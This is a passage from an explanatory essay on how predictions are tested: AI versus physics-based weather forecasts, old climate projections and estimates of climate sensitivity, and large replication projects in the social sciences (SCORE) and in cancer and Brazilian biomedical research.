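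Forecasters did not have to understand the networks to accept them, which is about as close as an empirical field gets to the proof checker's advantage. But a good score is evidence only for the quantity scored. For example, Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that through early September, Google DeepMind's model had predicted storm tracks better than the US National Hurricane Center, by as much as 30% five days ahead, but was only about level with the Center on wind strength. ECMWF's AI model also predicted tracks well the previous season, but its intensity forecasts were worse than climatology. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the intensity error to a third in tests on 2025 storms. The correction applies to the single forecast but not yet to the ensemble.

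AI forecasts still rely heavily on physics-based models. Most AI systems start from an estimate of the current weather that ECMWF makes by combining observations with a short physics-based forecast. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a system, now running in real time, that predicts directly from observations.

Even climatology is hard to beat when forecasting three to four weeks ahead. ECMWF has scored live forecasts at this range since August 2025 in a contest called the AI Weather Quest, which more than 45 teams have entered. The number of models that beat climatology has risen, and several of them use machine learning to correct a physics-based forecast instead of replacing it.

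### Record-breaking heat

Rare events hardly affect an average score, but they are often the ones people most need warnings about. Neural networks might also be expected to fail on them, because their training data contains nothing similar. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested GraphCast and other AI models on weather from 2020 that broke the 1979–2017 record for the same place and month. They found 162,751 heat records, but they counted every grid cell separately, so one heatwave can account for many of these.

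HRES forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind more accurately than the AI models at almost all lead times, although most of the AI models were more accurate on ordinary days. The AI models generally underestimated record heat, and their error grew the further the temperature exceeded the old record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data.

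Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, replied that this compared two different kinds of forecast. A model that minimises squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes, like the 20 metres per second wind described above, while HRES calculates one possible outcome. An average will usually fall short of outcomes picked afterwards for being extreme, even if the model has no cap.

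They compared ensembles instead, using forecasts for 2022. The AI models were WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast, and WeatherNext 2, which *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) had tested against GenCast. Three days ahead, their Brier scores for record heat were 21% to 24% better than those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Weather services usually correct the biases of such an ensemble before using it, but a standard correction improved its score by only 14%. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every run in the uncorrected physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI ensembles.

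The size of the advantage depends on which data count as the truth. Most grid cells contain no thermometer, so researchers compare forecasts with reconstructions of the weather. One reconstruction, ERA5, has 622,799 heat records for 2022. Another, ECMWF's operational analysis, has 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. Wessel and colleagues had used the operational analysis. With ERA5, most of the AI models' advantage disappeared, and the physics-based ensemble had better Brier scores for records at some times of day. They then compared the forecasts with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, on which neither AI model had trained directly, and the AI models again did better, by 7% to 19%.

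For heat, Wessel and colleagues have the better argument, because someone deciding whether to issue a warning needs a probability. But they don't fully account for the earlier result. Zhang and colleagues also looked at cases where both GraphCast and HRES had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES was still more accurate, and choosing cases by their outcome can't explain that. The later study also covers only one variable in one year, and doesn't show whether AI ensembles do as well on record rainfall or tropical cyclones.

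### Seventeen old projections

Climate modellers can't wait for thousands of outcomes. They can instead run a hindcast, in which they simulate past decades and compare the results with what happened. Hindcasts can expose a bad model, but they are weaker evidence for a good one, because modellers may have tuned its uncertain parameters to match the known outcome. Old projections are a better test because modellers published them before the predicted warming happened.

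A climate projection is difficult to check because it is conditional. It predicts the warming that will follow if greenhouse gases and other influences change in a certain way. Researchers who had evaluated old models noted on the climate science blog RealClimate (2019) that some of the models had assumed 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air by 2020. The actual figure was a little over 410. Even a model with perfect physics would have predicted too much warming from that assumption.

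Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), therefore tested 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 in two ways. They first compared each projection's predicted rate of warming with the observed rate, from its publication until 2017 or the end of the projection, whichever came first. Ten projections were consistent with observations, four predicted too much warming and three predicted too little.

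Their second comparison took account of the actual forcing. Forcing is the change that greenhouse gases, particles and other influences make to Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre. For each projection and for the real world, Hausfather and colleagues calculated how much warming had come with each unit of human-caused forcing, then scaled it to a doubling of carbon dioxide, which produces a forcing of about 3.7:

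implied warming = 3.7 × (temperature change ÷ change in forcing)

By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Each projection also received a skill score for both comparisons, with "no change in temperature" as the reference.

| Projection | Skill for warming over time | Skill for warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Manabe, 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
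| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| IPCC, first assessment, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Average of all 17 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Scenario B is the best-known case. James Hansen's team at NASA called it perhaps the most plausible of their three scenarios, and it overestimated later warming by about 54%, which critics have cited as a failure of climate models. Its forcing also rose 27% faster than the real forcing, mostly because the team expected more methane and more halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. Adjusting for that difference by dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an overestimate of roughly 21%, which is within the uncertainty of the comparison.

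The researchers adjusted the projections after the results were in, but they applied one formula to all of them, and it could count against a model as well as for it. This distinguishes the adjustment from the kind of rescue that Duhem described. Five projections that had failed the first comparison passed the second, while one from 1970 passed the first but failed the second. The adjustment also showed that several models from the 1970s got temperatures about right partly by luck. They left out the time the ocean takes to warm up, which made them too sensitive, and every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low, and the two errors partly cancelled.

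The 14 out of 17 result is still weaker evidence than it sounds. "Consistent" means that the 95% confidence interval for the difference between model and observation includes zero. This is more likely when the uncertainty is large, and the real forcing is quite uncertain. The 17 projections also aren't independent tests, because three came from one model and all 17 were tested against the same few decades of warming. "No change" is an easy reference to beat in a warming world, though it was a fair one in the early 1970s, when many people thought the world had been cooling. In its sixth assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, reused part of the comparison in a figure titled *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*.

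### Predictions with earlier answers

Some outputs of climate models have provided clearer tests than global temperature. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that more carbon dioxide would warm the surface and the lower atmosphere but cool the stratosphere, the layer that begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up. Satellites and weather balloons later measured this cooling. A brighter sun would have warmed both layers, so the pattern helps to rule out the sun as the main cause of recent warming. Ozone loss also cools the lower stratosphere, so measurements from higher up are a cleaner test of carbon dioxide's effect.

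The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in June 1991 provided another test. It put a layer of sunlight-reflecting particles into the stratosphere, and early in 1992 Hansen's team predicted that the world would cool by about half a degree before recovering. By late that year it had cooled by roughly that much. Researchers could check this prediction within months, and it didn't depend on guesses about future emissions.

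Scientists can therefore check climate models without waiting for 2100, the year their main predictions concern. But these successes support the mechanism much more than they support any particular amount of warming, because a model that warms by 2 °C when carbon dioxide doubles and one that warms by 5 °C will both produce a cooler stratosphere.

### The amount of warming

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide once ocean temperatures had stabilized. In 1979 a US National Academy of Sciences panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated it at 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The IPCC gave the same range in 1990. It raised the lower end to 2 °C in 2007 and returned it to 1.5 °C in 2013. In 2021 its sixth assessment narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4 °C, with a best estimate of 3 °C. "Likely" here means a probability of at least two-thirds.

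The estimated range of climate sensitivity hardly changed for four decades, despite far better computers, mainly because models disagreed about clouds. Low clouds reflect sunlight, so a small change in their cover as the world warms can add to the warming or reduce it. The IPCC narrowed the range by combining studies of individual processes, such as the response of low clouds, with measurements of warming since the nineteenth century and reconstructions of ancient climates, such as the last ice age. Pollution particles have hidden an uncertain part of recent warming, while estimates of ice-age temperatures depend on indirect traces in sediments and ice. These two weaknesses are largely unrelated, which makes this a good case of triangulation. The IPCC did not use the models' own sensitivities to set the range, and some of the newest models had sensitivities above 5 °C.

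The exceptional heat of 2023 and 2024 reopened the argument. Global temperature in 2023 beat the previous record by more than a tenth of a degree, and 2024 was hotter still, about 1.55 °C above the late nineteenth century by the WMO's estimate. El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, explains some of the heat. Researchers have also pointed to a decline in low cloud and to a 2020 rule that cut sulphur in ship fuel, since sulphur pollution reflects sunlight and brightens clouds.

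Hansen and colleagues argued in 2025 that the cleaner fuel had a large effect and that climate sensitivity is about 4.5 °C. They reasoned that if pollution had been hiding more warming than most scientists thought, greenhouse gases must have been causing more. Others replied that natural variation on top of the known long-term warming could produce such hot years without any change to the IPCC's range. The difference between these explanations would be clearest in later decades, because a natural fluctuation fades while a cloud response to warming grows. A few hot years are not enough to tell them apart. Hausfather and colleagues likewise left the IPCC's 2007 projections out of their main analysis because they judged ten years of observations to be too few.

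### From weather skill to climate trust

A good record in weather forecasting provides some support for a physics-based climate model. Clouds respond to their surroundings within hours, so if a model handles them badly, its forecasts will go wrong quickly. Mark Rodwell and Tim Palmer used this fact in 2007 to test versions of a climate model with extremely high sensitivity. Some versions made such large errors in the first hours of a forecast that there was good reason to discount their climate projections.

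Accurate weather forecasts do not support a model's treatment of slow processes. An error that added one watt per square metre to the atmosphere would warm the air by about 0.04 °C over a five-day forecast, too little for a forecaster to notice. In a projection over decades, the same error would be more than a quarter as large as the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. Weather scores also provide very little information about how fast the deep ocean takes up heat or ice sheets melt.

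Weather forecasts stop being useful after roughly ten days because small errors in the starting conditions grow. This limit doesn't apply to climate projections, which don't depend on getting any particular day right. For example, people can be confident that July in Paris will be warmer than January even if they can't forecast the weather for 14 July.

The inference from good weather forecasts to reliable climate projections is much weaker for AI weather models. GraphCast was trained on weather from 1979 to 2017, and it doesn't predict carbon dioxide or the temperature of the deep ocean. Its forecasts were worst in the stratosphere, which was given the least weight in training, even though one of the clearest signs of greenhouse warming appears there. The good forecasts of record heat in 2022 don't make the inference stronger, because each started from a measurement of the atmosphere a few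 days earlier, which a projection for 2080 can't do. Much of the unusual heat was often already present when those measurements were taken.

Some researchers combine physical equations with neural networks. NeuralGCM, a Google model from 2024, uses equations for the large-scale movement of air and a network for smaller processes. Given observed sea temperatures, it reproduced several decades of climate, but its developers said it did not extrapolate to substantially different climates. Other researchers train networks on the output of physics-based climate models, which do simulate a much warmer world. They can check such a network against the original model in minutes, but if the original has the wrong climate sensitivity, an accurate copy will have it too.

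## Replicating the social and behavioural sciences

Psychologists and economists usually have to run another study to check a published claim. Since 2015, researchers have done this for whole samples of published claims. In the largest project, SCORE, about half the papers replicated, but that figure depends heavily on what counts as a replication.

### From psychology to SCORE

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, published the results of repeating 100 psychology studies. The original studies had reported 97 positive results, and just over a third of those were positive again. A team led by the economist Colin Camerer repeated 18 laboratory experiments in economics in 2016, and 11 of them replicated. In 2018 Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from the journals *Nature* and *Science*, and Gizmodo reported that 13 gave the original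 result.

Findings in economics seemed to replicate more often than those in psychology, but these samples of studies were small and the teams had chosen them in different ways. With only 18 experiments, a success rate of 61% is compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 80%.

SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) began in 2019 with money from DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. The agency wanted a quick way to judge how much to trust a published claim, and it needed replications to test forecasts made by people and machines. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part.

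The project started with a random sample of 3,900 papers, stratified to represent 62 journals and the years 2009 to 2018. Of these, 1,500 were eligible for replication. Each claim had to rest on a positive result from a statistical test of data about people or human groups. The coordinators then looked for teams with the right skills and resources, which made the selection no longer random. Teams began work on 198 papers and finished 164, testing 274 claims in all. Psychology supplied a quarter of the eligible papers but more than a third of the finished ones, probably because many psychology experiments are fairly easy to repeat. Nobody knows whether the more expensive studies would have replicated more or less often.

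Each team wrote a design and an analysis plan, using the original authors' materials where it could get them. An independent editor sent the plan to reviewers, including at least one original author if any agreed. The instructions were to test the claim in good faith, so a team could change the original method if that improved the test. The team registered the plan publicly before doing the research, which made it hard to adjust the analysis afterwards to get a preferred answer. For 98 papers the teams collected new data, and for the other 66 they found existing data that the original authors had not used.

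### The results

The usual criterion for success is a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. By that criterion, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports success for 151 of the 274 claims (55.1%). The rate for papers was 49.3% (95% confidence interval 43.8% to 54.7%). This rate weights papers equally, so each claim in a paper with four tested claims counts as a quarter. In the replications, about 40% of the papers showed no significant effect, and nearly 10% showed a significant effect with the opposite pattern.

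The effects also shrank, from a median correlation of 0.25 to one of 0.10. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one variable that the other accounts for, so that share fell from about 6% to 1%. Most of the shrinkage came from replications with new data, where the median fell from 0.28 to 0.11. In those that used existing data, it fell only from 0.13 to 0.10, though the two kinds of replication succeeded about equally often.

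| Discipline | Papers | Share replicated | Median correlation, original | Median correlation, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 36 | 47.2% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Economics | 24 | 42.5% | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Education | 13 | 63.1% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Political science | 15 | 52.0% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Psychology | 58 | 49.0% | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Sociology | 18 | 51.1% | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The differences in success rate between the disciplines in this table could easily be due to chance, and education's high rate comes from only 13 papers, so the table shouldn't be used to rank them. Economics had the lowest success rate here after doing better than psychology in the earlier projects, but SCORE's economics papers also covered finance and research outside the laboratory.

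### How the definition of success changes the rate

Large replication projects have often not clearly defined "reproducibility". *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* examined 49 papers from such projects and found a clear definition in only 23. The SCORE researchers applied 13 criteria to their results. The share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the criterion, although some criteria could be applied to only about two-thirds of the papers.

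Three of the criteria show why the range is so wide. The usual one, the significance criterion, produced the 49.3%. The interval criterion, which gave the lowest rate, counts a replication as successful if the original effect lies inside the replication's 95% confidence interval. The pooled criterion, which gave the highest rate, combines the two studies into one estimate, with more weight for the larger study. It counts a replication as successful if that estimate is significant and has the original pattern.

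Suppose an original study of 206 people found a correlation of 0.25, the median sample size and effect among SCORE's original studies. The table shows how three possible replications would fare under the criteria. The first has the median sample size and effect of SCORE's replications.

| Replication | Its 95% interval | Significance criterion | Interval criterion | Pooled criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
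| 0.10 in 545 people | 0.02 to 0.18 | Success | Failure | Success |
| 0.07 in 545 people | −0.01 to 0.15 | Failure | Failure | Success |
| 0.10 in 150 people | −0.06 to 0.26 | Failure | Success | Success |

The first replication confirms that there is an effect, but it also shows that the original estimate was too high. The third has the same estimate from fewer people, and it does neither. It passes the interval criterion only because it is too imprecise to rule out 0.25, and it can't rule out zero either. The pooled criterion is very generous because every original result in SCORE was positive. In this example, even a replication that found a correlation of 0.01 in 545 people would pass, because the original result would raise the pooled estimate enough to meet the criterion.

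The right criterion for a successful replication depends on the question. Statistical significance is a reasonable test of whether an effect exists. It was also the only criterion the researchers could apply to every paper, and it matched the replication teams' own judgments of success almost perfectly. But if someone plans to use the size of the effect, a significant replication result of 0.10 is poor confirmation of an original result of 0.25.

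A better formula wouldn't fully solve the problem, because one original study and one replication often contain too little information. *Evaluation of replication success* worked out how several criteria perform with samples like those in SCORE, and concluded that none could reliably tell success from failure.

### What a failed replication can mean

The most obvious explanation for a failed replication is that the original claim was false. A positive result that arose by chance, or because the researchers tried several analyses and reported the best one, will usually disappear when somebody repeats the study.

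A replication of a true claim can also fail because the study has too little power. SCORE's replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect effects as large as the original estimates, but those estimates were mostly too large, so the power to detect the true effects was usually lower. If every claim in a literature were true, with a correlation of 0.10, and researchers repeated each one with 545 people, each study would have only about 65% power, and about a third of the replications would fail.

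The original findings could also all be true and still overstate their effects, because of the selection for significant results described earlier. SCORE's researchers estimated that about 90% of the results they could extract from 200 of the papers were significant. Weaker results are mostly missing from the journals, so a fair repetition will tend to find a weaker result than the original.

The original researchers may offer another explanation, that the effect was real but the replication involved different people or a different time. SCORE's teams sometimes worked a decade or more after the original studies, and attitudes to a politician or a technology can change a lot in ten years. For psychology experiments, however, evidence suggests that such differences explain fairly little. In Many Labs 2, published in 2018, researchers repeated 28 findings in dozens of places each. About half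 replicated overall, and those that failed tended to fail nearly everywhere.

A related complaint is that the replicators did the experiment badly. Researchers tested this too, in a project called Many Labs 5. They took ten of the disputed replications from the 2015 psychology project, revised the procedures with advice from expert reviewers, and ran both versions. The effects in the revised versions were hardly any larger. This is good evidence that poor execution doesn't explain failed replications in general, but it could still explain a particular failure. The project also covered only psychology experiments, and a relationship like the one between wages and schooling can change in more ways as the economy changes.

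SCORE's overall rate therefore doesn't measure the share of claims that are true. The explanations are also linked, because a replication is more likely to have too small a sample if the original study exaggerated the effect.

### Is the direction usually right?

van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026), in *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism*, go further and argue that the replication rate is a poor measure of a field's quality. They assembled results from about 180,000 studies in medicine, economics, psychology, education and other fields. For each result they took the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and used the spread of these numbers to estimate how large the true effects were relative to the noise, with an adjustment for publication bias. In every dataset, a significant result had a high probability of being in the right direction but not a high probability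 of reaching significance again.

The earlier example shows how this happens. Suppose again that the true correlation is 0.10 and a study has 206 people. The study has about a 30% chance of a significant result in the right direction, and less than a 0.1% chance of one in the wrong direction. So almost every significant result from such studies has the right direction, but an exact repetition will succeed only about 30% of the time.

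Even good studies can give very different results when repeated. In a study with 80% power, the true effect is 2.8 times the standard error. Chance can easily move the estimate by two standard errors in either direction, so it could fall anywhere from 0.8 to 4.8 standard errors above zero. Van Zwet and colleagues point out that the low end would look like no evidence at all (p = 0.42) and the high end like overwhelming evidence (p ≈ 0.0000016), even though the design and the true effect are the same.

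They also object to sorting claims into true and false, as in Ioannidis's model. They think that effects in these fields are rarely exactly zero, and that no amount of data can distinguish a zero effect from a very small one. On this view, a low replication rate mostly shows that researchers study small effects with noisy methods.

I would expect most statisticians to grant the arithmetic.

This is only partly reassuring. Among SCORE's papers, about one in six of the replications that were significant in either direction pointed the opposite way from the original. There should have been hardly any of these if the originals were nearly always right about the direction and the replications tested the same effects. Some of the effects may really have reversed in a new setting. The calculation by van Zwet and colleagues applies to an exact repetition and assumes that the estimates are unbiased,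 so it doesn't account for confounding. For example, the observational studies of hormone therapy described earlier agreed on a direction, but the randomised trial contradicted them.

The direction of an effect is also often not enough to act on. In a comparison of two equal groups, correlations of 0.25 and 0.10 correspond to differences of about a half and a fifth of a standard deviation. A school deciding whether to pay for a tutoring programme needs to know which of those to expect. *Evaluation of replication success* gives some support to both sides. It pooled each SCORE original with its replication and could reject "no effect" in 59% to 81% of the pairs, depending on the method, but the pooled estimates were much closer to the small effects in the replications than to the original effects.

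### Running the same analysis again

Anyone with a study's data and code can rerun the analysis to check whether the original authors calculated their result correctly, which a replication with new data doesn't show. Rerunning the analysis is the closest social science comes to a proof checker, because chance has almost no effect on the answer. It also takes much less work than a replication with new data.

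For most papers, the data needed to reproduce the results aren't available. Miske and colleagues, who carried out SCORE's reproducibility study, looked for the data behind 600 papers and could get the authors' data for only 144, or 24%. For 38 others, they found the original sources, such as census records, and could try to rebuild the dataset. Availability varied widely by field, with data available for more than half of the political science papers but hardly any of the education papers.

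Researchers tried to reproduce the results of 143 papers. A result counted as precisely reproduced if every number matched, and as approximately reproduced if the numbers came within 15% of the original and any p-value within 0.05. They reproduced 54% of the papers precisely and 74% at least approximately.

Whether a paper's results could be reproduced depended mostly on what its authors had shared. With both data and code, 77% of papers reproduced precisely and 91% at least approximately, according to the Center for Open Science. When analysts had to rebuild the dataset from public sources, the figures were 11% and 38%. Many of those failures may be due more to missing instructions than to wrong results, since a short methods section rarely describes every step. But authors who share everything may also be more careful. If so, the papers that nobody could test would do worse than the ones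 in the sample.

The Center reports that SCORE's measures of repeatability and credibility were only weakly related to each other, so a paper whose numbers reproduce may not be much more likely than another to replicate with new data.

### Five analysts, one dataset

Even a correct calculation is only one of several that the authors could have made. The claim that richer people trust strangers more, for example, leaves an analyst to decide whether to use personal or household income, what to do with people who refused to answer, and which other characteristics to adjust for.

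For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses of 100 published claims, at least five for each claim. They had the original data and paper, and used whatever analysis they thought best. To compare the results, the researchers converted them where possible to Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations.

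Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original effect. This tolerance is narrow, since chance alone gives the estimate a standard error of about 0.14 in a study of 200 people divided into two equal groups. With a tolerance of 0.20, the share rose to 57%. The conclusions agreed more often than the estimates, with 74% of the reanalyses supporting the original claim, 24% finding no effect or an inconclusive one, and 2% finding the opposite. All the analysts supported the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims, and more than half did for 80.

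The evidence doesn't favour incompetence as the explanation for the disagreement. Analysts who rated themselves as more expert were no closer to the original results, and reviewers who examined a subset of the analyses did not trace the disagreement to poor statistics. Larger samples didn't help either. Study design did seem to matter. In the same robustness study, 44% of reanalyses of experiments fell within the narrow tolerance, compared with 28% for observational studies. Experimenters control what happens to each group, which leaves fewer choices to make in the analysis.

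The reanalyses also tended to give smaller effects, with a median of 0.35 against 0.43 in the originals. Sampling luck can't explain this, because the sample was the same. Perhaps the original authors favoured analyses that gave larger effects, or the new analysts favoured ones that gave smaller effects. If the first explanation is true, some of the shrinkage in SCORE's replications comes from the choice of analysis rather than from chance.

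These figures could be too optimistic or too pessimistic. The researchers excluded papers whose data they couldn't get and papers that failed a reproduction attempt, so the sample leaves out some of the weakest work. Analysts might also have followed the original paper's approach after reading it. But some analysts may have wanted to find something new, and five people can't cover every reasonable analysis.

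Registering an analysis plan in advance, as SCORE's replication teams did, stops researchers from choosing the analysis with the most favourable result after seeing the data, but other analyses may be just as reasonable as the registered one. A replication that copies the original analysis can therefore succeed repeatedly even if a different, equally defensible analysis would have found no effect.

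### Papers from 2009 to 2018

All three SCORE studies used papers that were at least seven years old when the results came out. Many of the authors had designed their research before the 2015 psychology project made replication a common concern. Since then, more journals have started requiring authors to share data and code, and some check that a paper's results reproduce before publishing it. The Center for Open Science suggests that newer work may hold up better for this reason.

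That is most plausible for reproducibility, where sharing made such a large difference and was already more common among the newer papers in the sample. The case is weaker for replication. SCORE found no significant change in the replication rate by year of publication, although a sample of 164 papers spread over ten years could easily miss a modest improvement. Sharing a dataset also doesn't make the sample larger. And van Zwet and colleagues list newer problems that could lower the rate, including paper mills (businesses that sell fabricated papers) and fake papers written by AI.

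## Replicating laboratory biology

Repeating a biology experiment may require a particular strain of mouse, cells that carry a particular gene, and instructions that specify how many cells to inject and where, while a psychology experiment can often be repeated with the original questionnaire and a few hundred volunteers. Two large projects have tried to repeat biology experiments, one from famous cancer papers and the other from ordinary Brazilian biomedical papers. By most criteria, fewer than half of the original positive results replicated in either project. Both teams also found that replication attempts often run into problems before they can test the original result.

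### From 193 experiments to 50

In 2011 and 2012 two drug companies, Bayer and Amgen, reported that they had confirmed only 25% and 11% of the promising findings they tried to repeat, mostly in cancer research. They published very little about which studies failed or how they tested them. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to run a similar check in public. It began in 2013 with a $1.3 million grant, according to the Center for Open Science's *Reproducibility Project* overview, and focused on preclinical research, the work in cells and animals that comes before trials in people.

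The team selected 193 experiments from 53 widely cited papers published between 2010 and 2012. It submitted detailed plans for only 32 of those papers to the journal *eLife*, where reviewers had to approve each plan before laboratory work could begin. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes how the project shrank.

| Stage | Experiments remaining |
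|---|---|
| Selected | 193 |
| Kept after contact with the original authors | 110 |
| Included in a plan sent for review | 97 |
| Included in an accepted plan | 87 |
| Started | 76 |
| Completed | 50 |

The first problem was that the team could not repeat any of the 193 experiments from the published paper alone. The better papers left out details such as catalogue numbers for chemicals, while one of the worst left out how many cells the researchers had injected into each mouse and on which days they had taken measurements. The team asked the original authors for their data and got nothing for 68% of the experiments. Authors were very or extremely helpful with 41% of the experiments and no help at all with 32%, and some questioned whether replication was worth doing.

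One laboratory agreed to share a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that the experiment needed, but after more than a year the two institutions still hadn't completed the legal agreement, so the replicators built the plasmid themselves, which took more time and money.

More problems appeared once lab work began. Two-thirds of the experiments the team started needed changes to the reviewed procedure, and the team could make those changes in full for only 41% of those experiments. In one study of brain tumours, at least 80% of the cells had to carry an inserted gene before the main experiment could begin. The replicators tried new cells, new plasmids and the original authors' suggestions, but never reached 80% and eventually stopped. They had not tested the original claim, so they could not say that it had failed. According to *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility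 Project*, work on four papers ended like this, with no experimental outcome.

The process took an average of 197 weeks per paper, or almost four years, of which the experiments took 90 weeks. Grens, in *Reproducibility Initiative Shrinks*, reports that the team had expected to spend $25,000 to $35,000 on each study and cut its plans from 50 papers to 37 when the cost approached $40,000. The final cost was about $53,000 per experiment. At that price, all 193 would have cost around $10 million, nearly eight times the original grant. Nobody knows whether the dropped experiments would have replicated more or less often than the 50 the team finished.

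### How the cancer findings held up

The 50 experiments contained 158 separate effects, such as whether a treatment shrank tumours and whether it also helped the mice live longer. In *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021) applied several criteria for success, most similar to those in SCORE. They added the prediction interval, the range that should contain 95% of repeat results, allowing for chance error in both studies. The table covers the 112 effects for which the original papers gave usable numbers. A "null" effect is one where the original researchers reported finding nothing.

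| Criterion | Positive effects (97) | Null effects (15) |
|---|---|---|
| Significant in the same direction, or null again | 43% | 73% |
| Original effect inside the replication's 95% confidence interval | 18% | 73% |
| Replication effect inside the original's 95% confidence interval | 43% | 80% |
| Replication effect inside the prediction interval | 58% | 80% |
| Both studies pooled | 62% | 67% |
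| At least three of these five | 40% | 80% |

If the replications had been consistent with the originals, about 87% of the positive effects should have been significant again. The high rates for null effects are less reassuring than they look, because there were only 15 such effects and two small experiments can easily both miss a real effect. When the team pooled each original with its replication, a third of the null effects became significant. Such a change would matter if, for example, the original null result had been that a drug was not toxic.

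The median positive effect fell from 2.96 standard deviations in the original experiments to 0.43 in the replications, a drop of 85%. Small samples in the original experiments probably explain a good part of this. The median original effect came from eight samples, and if a researcher compares four samples with four others, the difference has to be at least 1.7 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level. If the true effect were 0.43, every significant result from such an experiment would be at least four times the true size.

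In animal experiments, only 3 of 25 positive effects were significant in the same direction when replicated, compared with 39 of 72 in the other experiments. The animal effects were smaller to begin with, so fewer remained detectable even though they did not shrink much more than the others. None of the original papers said that the researchers measuring the animals were blind to which ones had been treated.

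The failures may have happened because the replicators lacked the original laboratories' skill or materials. If so, replications should have gone better when the original authors shared materials or answered questions well, but the team found no consistent link. With only 23 papers, the team could have missed one.

Reviewers also found it easier to explain a failure than to predict it. Before one replication, on a bone cancer called Ewing's sarcoma, they did not object when the team planned to use some cell lines that the original study had not used. After the replication found no significant effect, they suggested that the different cell lines were the reason and asked the team to call the result inconclusive, but the team refused. The reviewers may have been right about the cells, but this is Duhem's problem again, and only another experiment could show which assumption had failed.

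Rodgers and Collings (2021) concluded in *What have we learned?*, *eLife*'s closing editorial, that preclinical cancer research is less reproducible than it should be. In *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, Kane and Kimmelman (2021) compared such research to a diagnostic machine that selects which ideas go on to clinical trials. They agreed that many of the findings it selects don't reproduce, but argued that we also need to know how it handles real effects. A stricter standard of evidence would stop more false leads but could also stop some useful treatments.

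### Ordinary experiments in Brazil

Famous papers may replicate better or worse than ordinary ones. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, which released its results in 2025 and published a revised version in *eLife* in 2026, randomly sampled papers by Brazilian researchers from 1998 to 2017. It selected 60 experiments, 20 for each of three common methods. In the MTT assay, living cells turn a yellow dye purple, so the depth of colour indicates how many cells are alive and active. RT-PCR copies a cell's RNA into DNA and multiplies the DNA, which lets researchers estimate how active a gene is. The elevated plus maze is a raised, cross-shaped platform with two walled arms and two open ones. Researchers treat a rat or mouse that spends more time in the open arms as less anxious.

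The coordinators considered only experiments with a significant result that the paper's title or abstract mentioned. Each experiment also had to use materials that anyone could buy and be expected to cost no more than about $1,300 to replicate. These requirements made the project affordable but favoured simple experiments.

They assigned each experiment to three laboratories, which did not see the original paper or its result until they had finished. Fifty-six laboratories carried out 143 of the 180 planned replications, covering 56 of the 60 experiments. A committee then judged 90 of those replications valid, which left 45 experiments for the main analysis.

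Depending on the criterion, 20% to 44% of the experiments replicated. The lowest rate came from pooling each experiment's replications and requiring a significant effect in the original direction. The highest came from checking whether the original effect fell inside the replications' prediction interval, a test that is easier to pass when the replications disagree. The laboratories themselves judged that 42% replicated, but many counted any effect in the original direction as a success. SCORE's rate of about half cannot be fairly compared with these rates because the two projects chose and tested their claims so differently.

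Effects shrank here too, in 41 of the 45 experiments. The median difference between an experiment's two groups was 80% in the original experiments and 8% in the replications.

The variation reported in the original experiments was also suspiciously low. Relative to the average measurement, it was typically 45% lower than in the replications, and 72% lower for RT-PCR. The replicators may have worked less precisely, or the original researchers may have dropped awkward data points or counted several measurements of one cell culture as separate experiments.

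Either way, the difference reduced the replications' statistical power. The coordinators had chosen sample sizes to give each one 95% power if the original figures were right. If the real variation is 1.8 times as large, as the 45% figure implies, power falls to roughly 50% even when the original effect size is exactly correct. But low power explains only some of the failures. Among the 35 experiments whose replications together had adequate power, the success rate was only 26% to 38% on the three main statistical criteria.

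Because the project used several laboratories, it could compare the replications with each other as well as with the original papers. The laboratories often disagreed with each other, but they disagreed more with the original papers. Since they did not know the original results and had no reason to want a particular answer, this suggests that some of the disagreement with the papers came from the published experiments, perhaps because journals and authors had favoured striking results.

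### When the replicators get it wrong

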